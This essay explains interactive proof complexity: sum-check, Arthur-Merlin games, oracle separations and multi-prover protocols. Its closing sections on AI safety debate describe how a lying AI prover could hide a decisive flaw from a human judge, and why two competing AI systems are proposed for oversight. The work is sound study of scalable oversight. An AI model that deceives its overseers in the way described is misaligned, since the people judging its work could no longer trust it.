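A coin-flipping critic was almost useless in the prime-counting debate because it was so likely to miss the lie. The new proofs rewrite the claim as a statement about polynomials, where random checks almost always catch a lie. The simplest version, the sum-check protocol, verifies how many assignments make a formula true.

The formula "(x or y) and (z or not y)", where x, y and z are bits, is true for four of the eight possible assignments. A judge could check all eight by hand, but not the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments of a formula with 100 bits.

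The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial. *Lesson 12* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives the usual rules: "not A" becomes 1 − A, "A and B" becomes A·B, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). Applied to the example, they give

F(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz).

When the inputs are bits, F equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so the count is the sum of F over the eight assignments. But F also has a value at x = 7, where the formula has no meaning, and the protocol uses these extra values. To keep numbers short, the prover and the judge do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

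The protocol removes one variable from the sum in each round:

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(x), which it claims is the sum of F over both values of y and z. The judge checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed count, and draws a random number r₁ between 0 and 100.
2. The prover now has to justify the value g₁(r₁). It sends g₂(y), which it claims is F(r₁, y, 0) + F(r₁, y, 1). The judge checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) equals g₁(r₁), and draws r₂.
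3. The prover sends g₃(z), which it claims is F(r₁, r₂, z). The judge checks that g₃(0) + g₃(1) equals g₂(r₂), and draws r₃.
4. The judge computes F(r₁, r₂, r₃) without help and accepts if it equals g₃(r₃).

Here is the exchange when the judge draws 7, 10 and 3, first with a prover who truthfully claims 4 and then with one who claims 5. Each "value" is the polynomial evaluated at the random number, modulo 101.

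| Round | Random number | Polynomial for the claim 4 | Value | Polynomial for the claim 5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2x + 1 | 15 | 3x + 1 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | 6y² − 19y + 14 | 20 | −y² − 5y + 14 | 66 |
| 3 | 3 | 76z + 73 | 99 | 21z + 73 | 35 |

Both provers pass the check in every round. In round 2, for example, the liar's polynomial is 14 at y = 0 and 8 at y = 1, which add up to the 22 that the liar had to justify. But F(7, 10, 3) is 99, so the judge accepts the claim of 4 and rejects the claim of 5.

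The liar couldn't send the true polynomial 2x + 1 in the first round, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It sent 3x + 1 instead, which agrees with the true one only at x = 0. If the judge had drawn 0, a 1 in 101 chance, the value to justify would have been correct, and the liar could have won by telling the truth from then on. In the second round, two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, and the liar's polynomial agrees with the true one at y = 0 and y = 2. In the third round, two different straight lines can agree at no more than one point. The lie therefore survives with probability at most 1/101 + 2/101 + 1/101, or about 4%.

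Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If F has n variables, each with degree at most d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p. With 100 variables, degree 100 and a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, that is less than 10⁻²⁶. The prime must be larger than 2ⁿ so that two different counts never leave the same remainder, but it needs only about n binary digits, so the judge can compute with it.

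Coin flips can replace a skilled critic because a false claim forces the prover to send a false polynomial, which is wrong at nearly every point. Almost any random number then leaves the prover with another false claim to defend, so the judge doesn't need to know where the error is. The judge can check the last claim without help.

Lund and colleagues first used this idea to verify the permanent of an N-by-N matrix of zeros and ones, which counts the ways to pair off N boys and N girls when only certain pairs are allowed. The prover reduces a claim about one matrix to claims about smaller ones. The judge repeatedly merges two claims into one by asking about a random point on the line through the two matrices. The judge fails to catch a false claim with probability below N³/p, where p is a prime larger than N!. For N = 20, that is less than 8,000 in 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Seinosuke Toda proved that every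 problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting of this kind.

PSPACE requires one more step. A quantified formula mixes "there is" with "for all", and the natural polynomial for "for all y, G(x, y)" is the product G(x, 0)·G(x, 1). The degree in x can double with each quantifier, so after 100 quantifiers the prover might have to send a polynomial with about 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables, and Alexander Shen later did it with degree-reduction operators. The operator for x replaces G(x) with (1 − x)·G(0) + x·G(1), which agrees with G when x is a bit and is linear in x. Each replacement adds a round in which the prover sends G as a polynomial in x, and the judge checks that this combination has the claimed value, then draws a new random number for x.

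When the answer is no, the honest side in these proofs is the coin-flipper. It ignores everything the prover writes and still wins with high probability against every prover, so an honest debater can be oblivious without weakening soundness. The coin-flipper can also argue for yes, because PSPACE contains the complement of each of its problems. The debater arguing for no then acts as the prover.

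### When the coins have to fall

The random numbers protect the judge only if the prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next number. Suppose the prover who claims 5 knows the first number will be 7. It can send 33x + 87. The values at 0 and 1 are 87 and 19, which add up to 5 modulo 101, and the value at 7 is 15, which is correct. The prover can then answer the remaining rounds truthfully and win.

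A different protocol might tolerate an earlier announcement, so the general question is what a judge can decide under each timing:

- If the random challenges arrive one at a time, with the prover replying to each, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE.
- If the judge publishes all the challenges first and the prover then writes a single text, the class is AM, for Arthur first and Merlin second.
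- If the prover writes its whole text first and the judge then flips coins to check it, the class is MA.

AM and MA are randomised versions of Π2 and Σ2 in which coin flips replace the no debater's text. Babai and Moran observe that AM lies inside Π2 and that MA lies inside both Π2 and Σ2. The discussion of sealed texts used MA proofs, which are checked by a randomised test, and had the debaters jointly supply the test's random bits.

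Σ2 and Π2 appear to be different, but every problem in MA is also in AM. Suppose the prover's text has 100 bits. The judge repeats its random test until each text for a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, so the chance that any of them passes on the same random bits is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The judge can therefore publish the bits before the prover writes, and a dishonest prover who reads them will almost certainly find no text that passes.

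Babai and Moran proved that any Arthur-Merlin game with a constant number of moves (two or more) can be replaced by a two-move AM game. They also showed that longer games can decide the same problems with half as many moves. Each halving lengthens the messages, however, so repeating it doesn't reduce a polynomial number of moves to a constant. Similarly, Lund and colleagues could reduce the number of rounds in their protocol for the permanent to any fixed fraction of N, but not to a constant.

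There is good evidence that no constant number of moves is enough. If AM contained coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved this first, and Babai and Moran give a short proof. In a Σ2 problem, Merlin claims that some text y withstands every objection. He can write y, which leaves a coNP claim that, by assumption, an AM game can settle. The whole game has three moves, by Merlin, Arthur and Merlin, so it reduces to AM. Σ2 would then lie inside AM, and so inside Π2. But nobody has proved that AM is smaller than PSPACE, so the advantage of revealing challenges one at a time also rests on a conjecture.

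Publishing the challenges first can let later readers check a proof for themselves. A prover who answers a judge's questions in person convinces only someone who trusts that the questions were random. Babai and Moran suggest that people might agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and keep the prover's reply to it. An MA proof is easier to pass on, since each reader can flip new coins. Lund and colleagues think of MA as the class of publishable proofs.

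In all these games the prover sees the coins once they fall. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had independently proposed proofs in which the judge keeps its coins secret and shows the prover only messages computed from them. This secrecy can matter a great deal within a protocol. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of labelled points have different structures. The judge secretly picks one, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. An unlimited prover can always tell if the structures differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right. If the prover could see the judge's choice, it would always answer correctly, even when the structures are the same.

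Goldwasser and Sipser nevertheless proved that any proof with secret coins can be replaced by one with open coins and at most two extra moves. Babai and Moran give a direct protocol with open coins for the network problem. So with a single prover, hiding the coin flips doesn't let a judge decide anything more, although the rules may have to change when the flips are open.

### Strategies short enough to hand in

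The prover in a sum-check adapts to random numbers it can't predict, so a table of its replies would need an entry for every possible sequence of those numbers. Condon and Ladner (1992), in *Interactive proof systems with polynomially bounded strategies*, showed that provers whose entire strategy has polynomial size can prove exactly the problems in MA.

In one direction, an MA prover sends one text, which is already a short strategy. In the other, a prover with a short strategy can write it down and send it to the judge, who then flips the coins and runs the conversation alone. Some short strategy usually wins if the claim is true, and none usually wins if it is false, so the written strategy followed by the judge's coin flips is an MA proof, however many rounds the original conversation had.

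Condon and Ladner note that a limit on the number of coin flips also guarantees a short strategy. If the judge flips only 20 coins during a conversation about a question of 1,000 bits, there are about a million possible coin sequences, roughly the square of the question's length. A table with a reply for each is therefore polynomial in the question's length. In general, the prover loses nothing by writing its replies in advance if the number of flips is proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

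The result also applies to provers that are programs or trained networks, as long as their size and running time are polynomial. The prover can adapt to every challenge, but the judge could reach the same verdict by questioning a copy of the prover in private.

If small circuits could solve every problem in PSPACE, they could also compute the sum-check prover's replies. The prover could then submit the circuits, and PSPACE would equal MA. This is a tighter collapse than the earlier one into S₂P, because S₂P contains MA. If PSPACE is larger than MA, as complexity theorists expect, the honest prover's strategy is too long to submit, even against an opponent that only flips coins.

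### A judge who reads only a few bits

In Arthur-Merlin games the judge reads everything the players write. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, studied how much of a debate a judge could skip. In their model, two skilled debaters write for polynomially many rounds. The judge then flips a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, and uses them to choose a constant number of bits from the debate. It chooses all the bits before reading any of them. A true claim always wins, and a false claim loses with probability at least 2/3. Such debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

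Condon and colleagues then replaced the second debater with a coin-flipper and found that the judge can verify the same class of problems. The judge still flips few coins of its own and reads a constant number of bits, so it never looks at most of the debate. The proof first reduces what the judge reads to a constant number of the prover's rounds and a constant number of single bits from the coin-flipper. It then has the prover encode its messages so that the judge can check those rounds by reading a few bits of each. The coin-flipper can't encode its messages, so the first step must reduce what the judge reads from it to single bits.

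Condon and Ladner's limit doesn't apply to this result, even though the judge flips few coins, because the random debater flips polynomially many more during the debate and the prover has to respond to them.

Condon and colleagues used this work to show that some problems involving chance are as hard to approximate as to solve exactly. One is a solitaire version of Mah-Jongg, in which the player removes matching pairs of tiles while other tiles lie hidden in random order. When the game can have any number of tiles, estimating the best possible chance of winning is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, even if the estimate can be off by a certain factor that grows as a power of the number of tiles.

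Feigenbaum describes a stronger example in which a player and a coin take turns setting the variables of a formula. Any PSPACE question can be translated into such a formula. If the answer is yes, the player can always satisfy the formula. If the answer is no, the player's best chance of satisfying it is below 2 to the power −n^ε, where n is the number of variables and ε can be any fixed number less than 1. With 1,000 variables and ε = 0.9, that is less than 2⁻⁵⁰¹. The gap between the two chances is therefore close to 1, the largest possible, whereas in the direct translation of quantified formulas into games against nature it could be as small as 2⁻ᵏ.

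### Two debaters in separate rooms

A single prover needs many rounds to reach PSPACE, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that two competing provers can reach it in one round. In their game, the judge sends each debater a private question and gets a private reply from each. Both debaters may choose their strategies at random, and the judge must be clearly more likely to accept when the correct answer is yes than when it is no. Feigenbaum reports Feige and Kilian's result as part of a wider study of games in which the judge passes messages and each debater may see only some of them.

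Each debater hears only the judge, so in this sense both are oblivious. With one prover, a private question and a reply can decide only problems in AM, so the second prover makes up for all the missing rounds.

This is consistent with the theorem that sealed texts with a clear gap in the odds give only S₂P, even when the debaters draw their texts at random, because here the judge asks each debater a question. A sealed text is short enough to submit, and each debater could prove its case with a short list of texts. In Feige and Kilian's game, a strategy needs a reply to every question the judge might ask, so a list of strategies can be exponentially long. The judge samples only one reply from each debater, and neither debater knows what the judge asked the other.

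If the private exchanges continue for polynomially many rounds and both debaters remember everything they have seen and said, the class grows to EXP. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor had earlier found that such games also give EXP without a gap in the odds. So requiring a gap doesn't shrink the class over many rounds, but a one-round game with a gap reaches only PSPACE. In open games with polynomially many rounds, the class is PSPACE with or without a gap.

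Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Feige and Kilian give the debaters unlimited computing power and that their proof, like the proof that IP equals PSPACE, uses algebraic techniques. Feige and Kilian's proof therefore has the same drawbacks.

### The price of replacing a debater with coins

The prover has to do far more computation than the coin-flipper. To find the polynomial 2x + 1 in the three-variable example, the prover adds up F over the four settings of y and z. With 100 variables, the first sum has 2⁹⁹ terms for each value of x. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* states that an honest prover for a PSPACE problem needs at most the power of PSPACE, so polynomial memory is enough. The prover may still need exponential time, and no known general method avoids this.

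Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *Delegating Computation*, studied proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the judge in nearly linear time. They designed these proofs for problems already solvable in polynomial time, so that a client could hand a computation to a server and check the result quickly. As in debates between efficient honest debaters, this reduces the judge's work but doesn't let the judge decide more than a polynomial-time judge could alone.

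The protocol also requires a formula that the judge can turn into arithmetic. At the end of the example, the judge could evaluate F at x = 7, y = 10 and z = 3 because it knew where every "and", "or" and "not" stood. It could not have done so if part of the formula were an oracle, such as the one for ambiguous contract clauses, because an oracle only has answers for strings of bits. Lund and colleagues noted this limit when they published their theorem, saying that it does not relativise.

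## 1984 to 2025: why a black-box judge needs a responding opponent

To finish a sum-check on a formula that contains an oracle, the judge needs values that the oracle doesn't give. For example, if the oracle O takes two bits and the judge has drawn the random numbers 7 and 10, modulo 101, the judge needs O(7, 10), but the oracle accepts only 0s and 1s.

The judge could try to work out a suitable value. Exactly one polynomial is linear in both variables and agrees with O on bits:

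O(0, 0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + O(1, 0)x(1 − y) + O(0, 1)(1 − x)y + O(1, 1)xy.

At x = 7 and y = 10, this is 54 times the first answer, plus 38 times the second, 41 times the third and 70 times the fourth, modulo 101. Changing any one answer changes the total, so the judge has to ask all four questions. For an oracle that takes 50 bits, the judge would have to ask 2⁵⁰ questions, or about 10¹⁵. The prover could announce the value instead, but then the judge would have to trust the prover on the one step the judge is supposed to check alone.

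The proof fails because these values are missing. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow considered oracles that also report the values of such polynomials, and sketched a proof that IP again equals PSPACE when everyone can consult such an oracle.

A result relativises if it still holds when all parties may consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Baker, Gill and Solovay introduced the idea in 1975, when they constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. The trouble with O(7, 10) shows only that one particular proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. A counting argument shows more generally that no protocol lets a single prover convince a judge of every PSPACE claim about an oracle.

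### One yes among 2ⁿ questions

Suppose that O takes n-bit questions and a prover claims that O answers no to all 2ⁿ of them. The judge can talk to the prover for many rounds, flip secret coins and ask O up to q questions. Suppose also that when the claim is true, the judge accepts with probability at least 2/3.

The probabilities that the judge asks each of the 2ⁿ questions during this conversation add up to at most q, so it asks some question z with probability at most q/2ⁿ. Changing O's answer to z from no to yes makes the claim false. A lying prover can still send whatever the honest prover would have sent before the change. The judge then sees the same messages and answers unless it asks z, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − q/2ⁿ. Soundness requires this probability to be less than 1/3.

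With n = 50 and a million queries, the judge has about a 1 in 1.1 billion chance of finding the planted yes. To reject the false claim often enough, it would have to ask about a third of all the questions. At one question per second, that would take a human expert about 12 million years.

Longer conversations don't help, because the liar can imitate the honest prover for any number of rounds. Secret coins don't help either, since the liar doesn't need to know them. An honest prover can't direct the judge to a revealing question, because every answer is no when the claim is true.

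For each judge, this argument gives an oracle that defeats it. Fortnow and Sipser (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, gave a single oracle that defeats every judge. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, extended the result to several cooperating provers whom the judge questions separately. They list all polynomial-time judges and give each one its own question length, too long for any earlier judge to have asked about. They then set the oracle's answers at that length so that the judge gets the claim wrong. Their oracle answers yes everywhere except for one planted no.

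The claim that every answer from O is no belongs to coNP with access to O, because a single yes answer disproves it. So with Fortnow and Sipser's oracle, a single prover can't even prove every coNP claim, let alone every PSPACE claim.

### Oracles filled in by coin flips

Fortnow and Sipser designed their oracle to make judges fail, and human judgement presumably isn't designed that way. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1994) showed that the result doesn't depend on this design, since it also holds for a random oracle, where a coin flip decides each answer.

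A random oracle almost never answers no to everything, so Chang and colleagues needed a different claim. One that works is that O answers yes to an odd number of the 2ⁿ questions of length n. Changing any single answer changes whether this is true. If we pair up the oracles that differ only in their answer to a question the judge rarely asks, the judge behaves almost identically with both oracles in a pair, so it is usually wrong about one of them. Chang and colleagues prove that any given judge is wrong for at least a third of oracles at every sufficiently large n. To succeed, the judge has to be right at infinitely many lengths, and the probability of that is zero. There are only countably many judges, so with probability 1 they all fail on a random oracle.

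A computer can decide the same claim in polynomial memory by querying the oracle on every question in turn and keeping track only of whether the number of yes answers so far is odd. So for almost every oracle, IP is smaller than PSPACE.

Chang and colleagues group the questions into blocks to show that coNP also lies outside IP for almost every oracle. For n = 50, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) blocks of 25 questions each. The claim is that no block gets 25 yeses. A random oracle has no such block about 37% of the time and exactly one about as often. A judge with a million queries can look into at most 3% of the blocks, so a prover can hide a block of yeses in the same way as a single planted yes.

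These theorems don't limit what a judge can verify when it has a full description of the problem. After the 1988 result, Fortnow and Sipser conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle, but the sum-check protocol disproved this a year later. Charles Bennett and John Gill had proposed a more general principle, the random oracle hypothesis, that relationships between complexity classes that hold for almost all oracles also hold without one. IP and PSPACE are a counterexample, because they are equal without an oracle but differ for almost all oracles. Fortnow argues that nobody should have believed the hypothesis, because a random oracle contains a great deal of information that a problem can depend on, while an empty one contains none.

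### A critic who knows where to look

With a critic's help, the judge needs only one query to test the claim that O always returns no. If a yes is planted at z, the critic names z, the judge queries O at z, and O returns yes. If the claim is true, any query the critic suggests returns no.

This critic has to know the oracle well, since with no other source of information it might need 2⁵⁰ queries to find z. But it could write z down before the debate, without hearing anything from the arguer, and it would lose nothing if the arguer read it, because no reply can change O's answer. So the planted-yes argument shows that a judge needs an informed critic, but that critic can be precommitted.

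The judge has to read what the critic wrote. In the debates of Condon and colleagues, a judge could decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, proved that this fails for a random oracle, even for claims in NP. Suppose a claim depends on the oracle's answer to one 1,000-bit question, and the judge reads only 100 bits of the debate and makes at most a million queries. For any fixed coin flips, those 100 bits can lead the judge to at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 1,000,000 different questions, or about 2¹²⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, so a debater who knows the right question has almost no chance of getting the judge to ask it.

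Naming one question can't settle the claim that the number of yeses is odd, but the debaters can settle it by repeatedly halving the set of questions, as in the prime-counting debate. In each round, the arguer says whether each half contains an odd or an even number of yeses, and the critic chooses which half to continue with. With 50-bit questions, a single question remains after 50 rounds, and the judge asks it. The critic again has to hear the arguer before each choice. If the arguer's original claim is false, a critic that chooses by coin flip has only a 2⁻⁵⁰ probability of picking the half with the false answer in every round.

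That tiny probability is enough if the judge doesn't need a clear gap in the odds. Chang and colleagues proved that a slight variant of Papadimitriou's games against nature, which require no such gap, still decides exactly the problems in PSPACE with any oracle. In the debate about snapshots of a computer's run, a coin replaces the critic, and the judge checks the last step, querying the oracle if necessary. So a coin-flipping critic loses the gap that the algebra in the sum-check provided when the claim involves a black box.

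Russell and Sundaram compared the two kinds of opponent. With any oracle, a judge who reads a debate between two skilled debaters can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. If one debater instead flips coins, and the judge needs a gap between its probabilities of accepting yes-instances and no-instances, it can decide exactly the problems in IP with that oracle. PSPACE and IP are equal without an oracle, but with a random oracle PSPACE is larger with probability 1.

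### Why a constant number of exchanges is not enough

The debate over whether the number of yeses was odd took 50 rounds, but a cleverer protocol might conceivably need only three. Nobody can prove that a constant number of exchanges is too few for some PSPACE problems, except relative to an oracle, where the proof uses circuits.

The connection comes from Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*. Let N = 2ⁿ be the number of questions, and treat the oracle's N answers as the input bits of a circuit. A debate with k blocks of moves then becomes a circuit as follows:

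1. Each "there is a message" becomes an OR gate with one branch for every possible message. Each "for all messages" becomes an AND gate.
2. Once the messages are fixed, the judge's verdict depends only on O's answers to its queries. An OR gate can list every sequence of answers that leads the judge to accept, with an AND gate to check each sequence.
3. If the last block is a "there is", its OR gate merges with the one from step 2. If it is a "for all", the judge's verdict can be rewritten as an AND of ORs, and the AND gates merge instead.

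The resulting circuit has k + 1 layers of gates, and its size is 2 to a power that is polynomial in n. If the debate decides whether the number of yeses is odd, the circuit computes the parity of N bits. A proof that every circuit computing parity with k + 1 layers must be larger therefore rules out the debate.

Furst and colleagues proved that circuits of constant depth need more than polynomial size to compute parity. This wasn't quite enough to give an oracle that separates PSPACE from the polynomial hierarchy, because 2 to a power polynomial in n can also be more than polynomial in N. Andrew Yao obtained the first sufficiently strong bound in 1985. Johan Håstad improved it in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, which showed that circuits with k + 1 layers need size at least 2 to a power that grows like N^(1/k), or 2^(n/k). For three blocks of moves and n = 300, that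 exponent is about 2¹⁰⁰, apart from a constant factor. If each message has a million bits and the judge makes a million queries, the debate's circuit has size only around 2 to the power of a few million.

Shallow circuits fail at parity because setting input bits at random simplifies them quickly. Suppose we set most of the bits this way. An AND gate with many inputs will probably receive a 0, which fixes its output, as a 1 does for an OR gate. Håstad's switching lemma shows that each round of random setting very probably removes a layer. After a few rounds, the circuit's output depends on only a few of the unset bits, whereas the parity depends on all of them.

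In 1986, Jin-Yi Cai extended the separation to random oracles by showing that shallow circuits of less than exponential size compute parity correctly on barely more than half of all inputs. László Babai independently found a simpler proof.

The limits on fixed debaters therefore no longer depend on a conjecture when the debate is about a black box. The earlier bounds still hold when everyone can consult the oracle, so a judge can decide only problems in the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy if one debater writes everything before the other replies, if both write at once, or if one follows a known polynomial-time rule. For almost every oracle, a judge cannot decide whether the number of yes answers is odd under any of these arrangements, although two debaters who keep responding to each other can settle it with one query.

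### What each extra turn adds

Claims that need only slightly more interaction than a protocol allows can also be out of reach. Suppose that O takes a contract x, a dispute y and an interpretation z, and returns whether a court would uphold that interpretation. The claim "there is a contract such that for every dispute there is an interpretation that a court would uphold" has the form

∃x ∀y ∃z O(x, y, z) = 1.

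Three blocks of moves and one query are enough to settle this nested claim. The yes debater writes a contract, the no debater raises a dispute, and the yes debater offers an interpretation. Albert Meyer asked whether there is an oracle for which no fixed number of blocks can settle all such claims, which would make the polynomial hierarchy infinite relative to that oracle.

This is harder to prove than the result about parity, because the claim is itself a shallow circuit, with one layer for each quantifier. The random settings have to greatly simplify every circuit with one layer fewer while leaving the claim's own structure largely intact. Michael Sipser identified a sufficient circuit bound in 1983, and Håstad proved it by choosing settings that fit the structure of the claim. But Håstad's settings, taken together, didn't produce uniformly random inputs, so his result gave a specially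 constructed oracle and left the question open for random oracles.

The random-oracle question stayed open until 2015, when Rossman, Servedio and Tan answered it in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits*. Their proof uses a sequence of random steps that set some inputs and merge groups of the others into single new variables, and the full sequence produces uniformly random inputs. They construct a formula with d layers such that any circuit with d − 1 layers, unless it is enormous, agrees with the formula on little more than half of all inputs. It follows that for a random oracle, with probability 1, each level of the polynomial hierarchy is larger than the one below it, so a judge who allows one more block of moves can always decide something new.

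We can prove these separations because the judge can learn about O only by asking questions, and we can count the questions. When the judge has a full description of the problem, it might find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Rossman and colleagues cite Ronald Book's theorem that if the hierarchy collapsed for a random oracle, it would also collapse without one. Their own result shows that it doesn't collapse for a random oracle, but leaves open whether it collapses without one.

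The theorem that two responding debaters reach PSPACE holds with every oracle O, because the proof doesn't depend on how O works. If the last disputed step in the debate about snapshots is a query to O, the judge makes the same query and compares the answers. The proof does assume that the computer's queries count towards its memory limit. Fortnow points out that otherwise a computer with polynomial memory could make exponentially long queries, which a polynomial-time judge couldn't read.

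### Human judges as black boxes

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the failure of IP = PSPACE with an oracle as a reason to have two AI systems compete. In 2025, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute turned this into a general rule that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team argues that people resemble oracles because we can ask a person a question, but we can't write the person down as a circuit or ask for an answer at a point such as (7, 10). Under this rule, reaching PSPACE takes two competing provers instead of one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes the rule as its starting point.

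The team calls the rule a heuristic and gives several caveats:

- They haven't defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result.
- Someone may find a useful application that breaks the rule. They would welcome this, since non-relativising techniques are often more powerful.
- The rule is for messy settings in which the judge is something like a person. With a stronger verifier, other techniques may work.
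- Relativising is necessary but not sufficient. A single oracle shared by everyone models human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machines' own intuition.

Fortnow objected to drawing conclusions about ordinary computation from results about random oracles. His objection doesn't defeat this argument, because the team uses an oracle as a model of the actual judge. The argument does depend on how good that model is. It is realistic in one respect, since a single answer among many can decide whether a piece of work is acceptable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A lying prover could hide such a flaw just as it hides a planted yes.

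The model is too pessimistic in another respect. The separations show that no single-prover protocol works for almost all oracles, but human judgement is one particular oracle, and it is far from random. A lawyer who finds a clause clear will usually find a near-identical clause clear too, and a judge who could rely on such patterns wouldn't have to check each clause separately. But a guarantee based on a pattern fails wherever the pattern does, and a dishonest prover has an incentive to look for those places.

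Debate requires two AI systems with equal abilities, at least one of which is truthful, and Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this. They also report a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system can both relativise for every computation and keep the judge efficient. If a computation's result depends on every one of a random oracle's answers being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look at narrower cases, and find that one prover is enough when the result stays the same despite a small fraction of wrong answers, or when the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial.

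## 1988 to 2020: when holding a prover to fixed answers helps the judge

Holding a prover to answers settled in advance can also help the judge, because a lying prover can then no longer adapt its answers to each question. Suppose four points are joined by six lines, one between every two points. A prover claims that it can colour the points with three colours so that no line has the same colour at both ends. This is false, because at least two of the four points must share a colour. But if the judge asks for the colours at the ends of one line, and the prover can choose them after hearing which line, it can name two different colours and always pass.

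If the prover has to settle the colours of all four points first, at least one of the six lines must join two points of the same colour, so a judge who then picks a line at random catches the lie with probability at least 1/6. After 26 such tests, each with a newly settled colouring, the chance that the judge has missed the lie is less than 1%. The rule doesn't hurt an honest prover whose points can be coloured, since it would give the same colours whichever line the judge chose.

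The judge could read a colouring of four points in full, but it can't read one of 2⁵⁰ points, so it needs another way to hold the prover to a single colouring.

### A second prover who hears less

A judge can hold a prover to fixed answers by questioning two provers who can't communicate. The judge picks a random line and asks the first prover for the colours at both ends. It then asks the second prover for the colour at one of those ends, chosen at random. It accepts if the first prover's two colours differ and the second prover's answer matches the first prover's colour for that end.

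The second prover hears only the name of a point, so its possible answers form a colouring in which two points share a colour. If the judge picks the line between those points, the first prover has to name different colours for its ends and so contradicts the second prover about at least one of them. The judge picks that line with probability 1/6 and that end with probability 1/2, so it catches the liars with probability at least 1/12 per round. Random answers don't help them, since a random strategy is an average of fixed ones. After 53 rounds, their chance of going undetected is below 1%.

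Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991), point out that the provers may confer between rounds, because the bound applies to each round whatever happened earlier. Playing all the rounds at once is less safe, because a prover who receives several questions together can let its answer to one depend on the others. Fortnow and colleagues claimed in an early version of their paper on separated provers that simultaneous rounds behave independently, but later withdrew the claim.

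The same paper compares the provers to two bank robbery suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. The separation also helps the suspects if they are innocent, because their matching stories are then some evidence that they are telling the truth.

### Provers as tables of answers

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced separated provers in 1988. Fortnow and colleagues showed that such provers are equivalent to a single prover who must fix its answer to every possible question before the conversation begins. We can picture this prover as a table with one entry for each question the judge might ask. Complexity theorists call the table an oracle, but the prover fills it in and may lie.

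The table can be exponentially long, and the judge looks up only a few entries, whereas in the sealed games each debater's text was short enough for the judge to read in full. A table also differs from an oblivious debater's list of messages because it contains a reply to every possible question, though each reply can't depend on the other questions.

Both directions of the equivalence have short proofs:

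- One table can hold the strategies of several provers. It needs an entry for each prover and each series of messages that the prover might have received.
- Two provers can stand in for a table. The judge puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the second. The second prover's answers define a table, and if the first prover departs from it anywhere, the judge has some chance of asking about that place.

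If the judge asks 100 questions, that chance is at least 1 in 100 per round. After 1,000 rounds, a pair that contradicts itself every time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going undetected. If the first prover sticks to the table, the pair can do no better than the table would.

Babai and colleagues remark that the difference between a table and an adaptive prover seems slight but apparently accounts for a huge increase in power. The difference matters because the memory-saving search for a single adaptive prover's best play, which keeps that case within PSPACE, treats each branch of the conversation separately. In a table, the same entry may come up in many branches and must be the same in all of them, so the search has to store every entry it has settled.

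Hiding some of the refuter's messages from the prover doesn't have this effect. Demirci and colleagues found that such debates still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE when the judge runs in polynomial time. Because the prover never reacts to the hidden messages, the refuter can leave those choices until the end, and what remains is an ordinary debate in which the two sides take turns. The prover still remembers its own earlier answers and can fit its next one to them.

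A computer program that starts afresh on every input behaves like a table, because earlier inputs can't affect its answers. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan used this to define a checker, which tests a program's answer by running the same program on other inputs. The checker very probably approves a program that is correct on every input, and very probably reports a fault if the program's answer to the input being checked is wrong. Blum and Kannan showed that a problem has such a checker if tables containing only correct answers to that problem can prove both its yes answers and its no answers.

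### Two separated provers and NEXP

NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no questions where a yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. "Exponential" here means 2 to a power that is polynomial in the question's length. The colouring problem is in NEXP when the number of points is exponential. For example, a small circuit might take the 50-bit names of two points and output whether a line joins them. The circuit may fit on a page, but a colouring of all 2⁵⁰ points has about 10¹⁵ entries.

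Babai and colleagues proved that a judge with two separated provers can decide every problem in NEXP. Fortnow and colleagues had already shown that it can't decide any others. If the judge takes at most t steps, its questions have at most t bits, so there are fewer than 2ᵗ⁺¹ of them. A nondeterministic exponential-time computer can guess the provers' answers to all of them, run the judge on all 2ᵗ sequences of coin flips, and accept if more than half of the runs accept.

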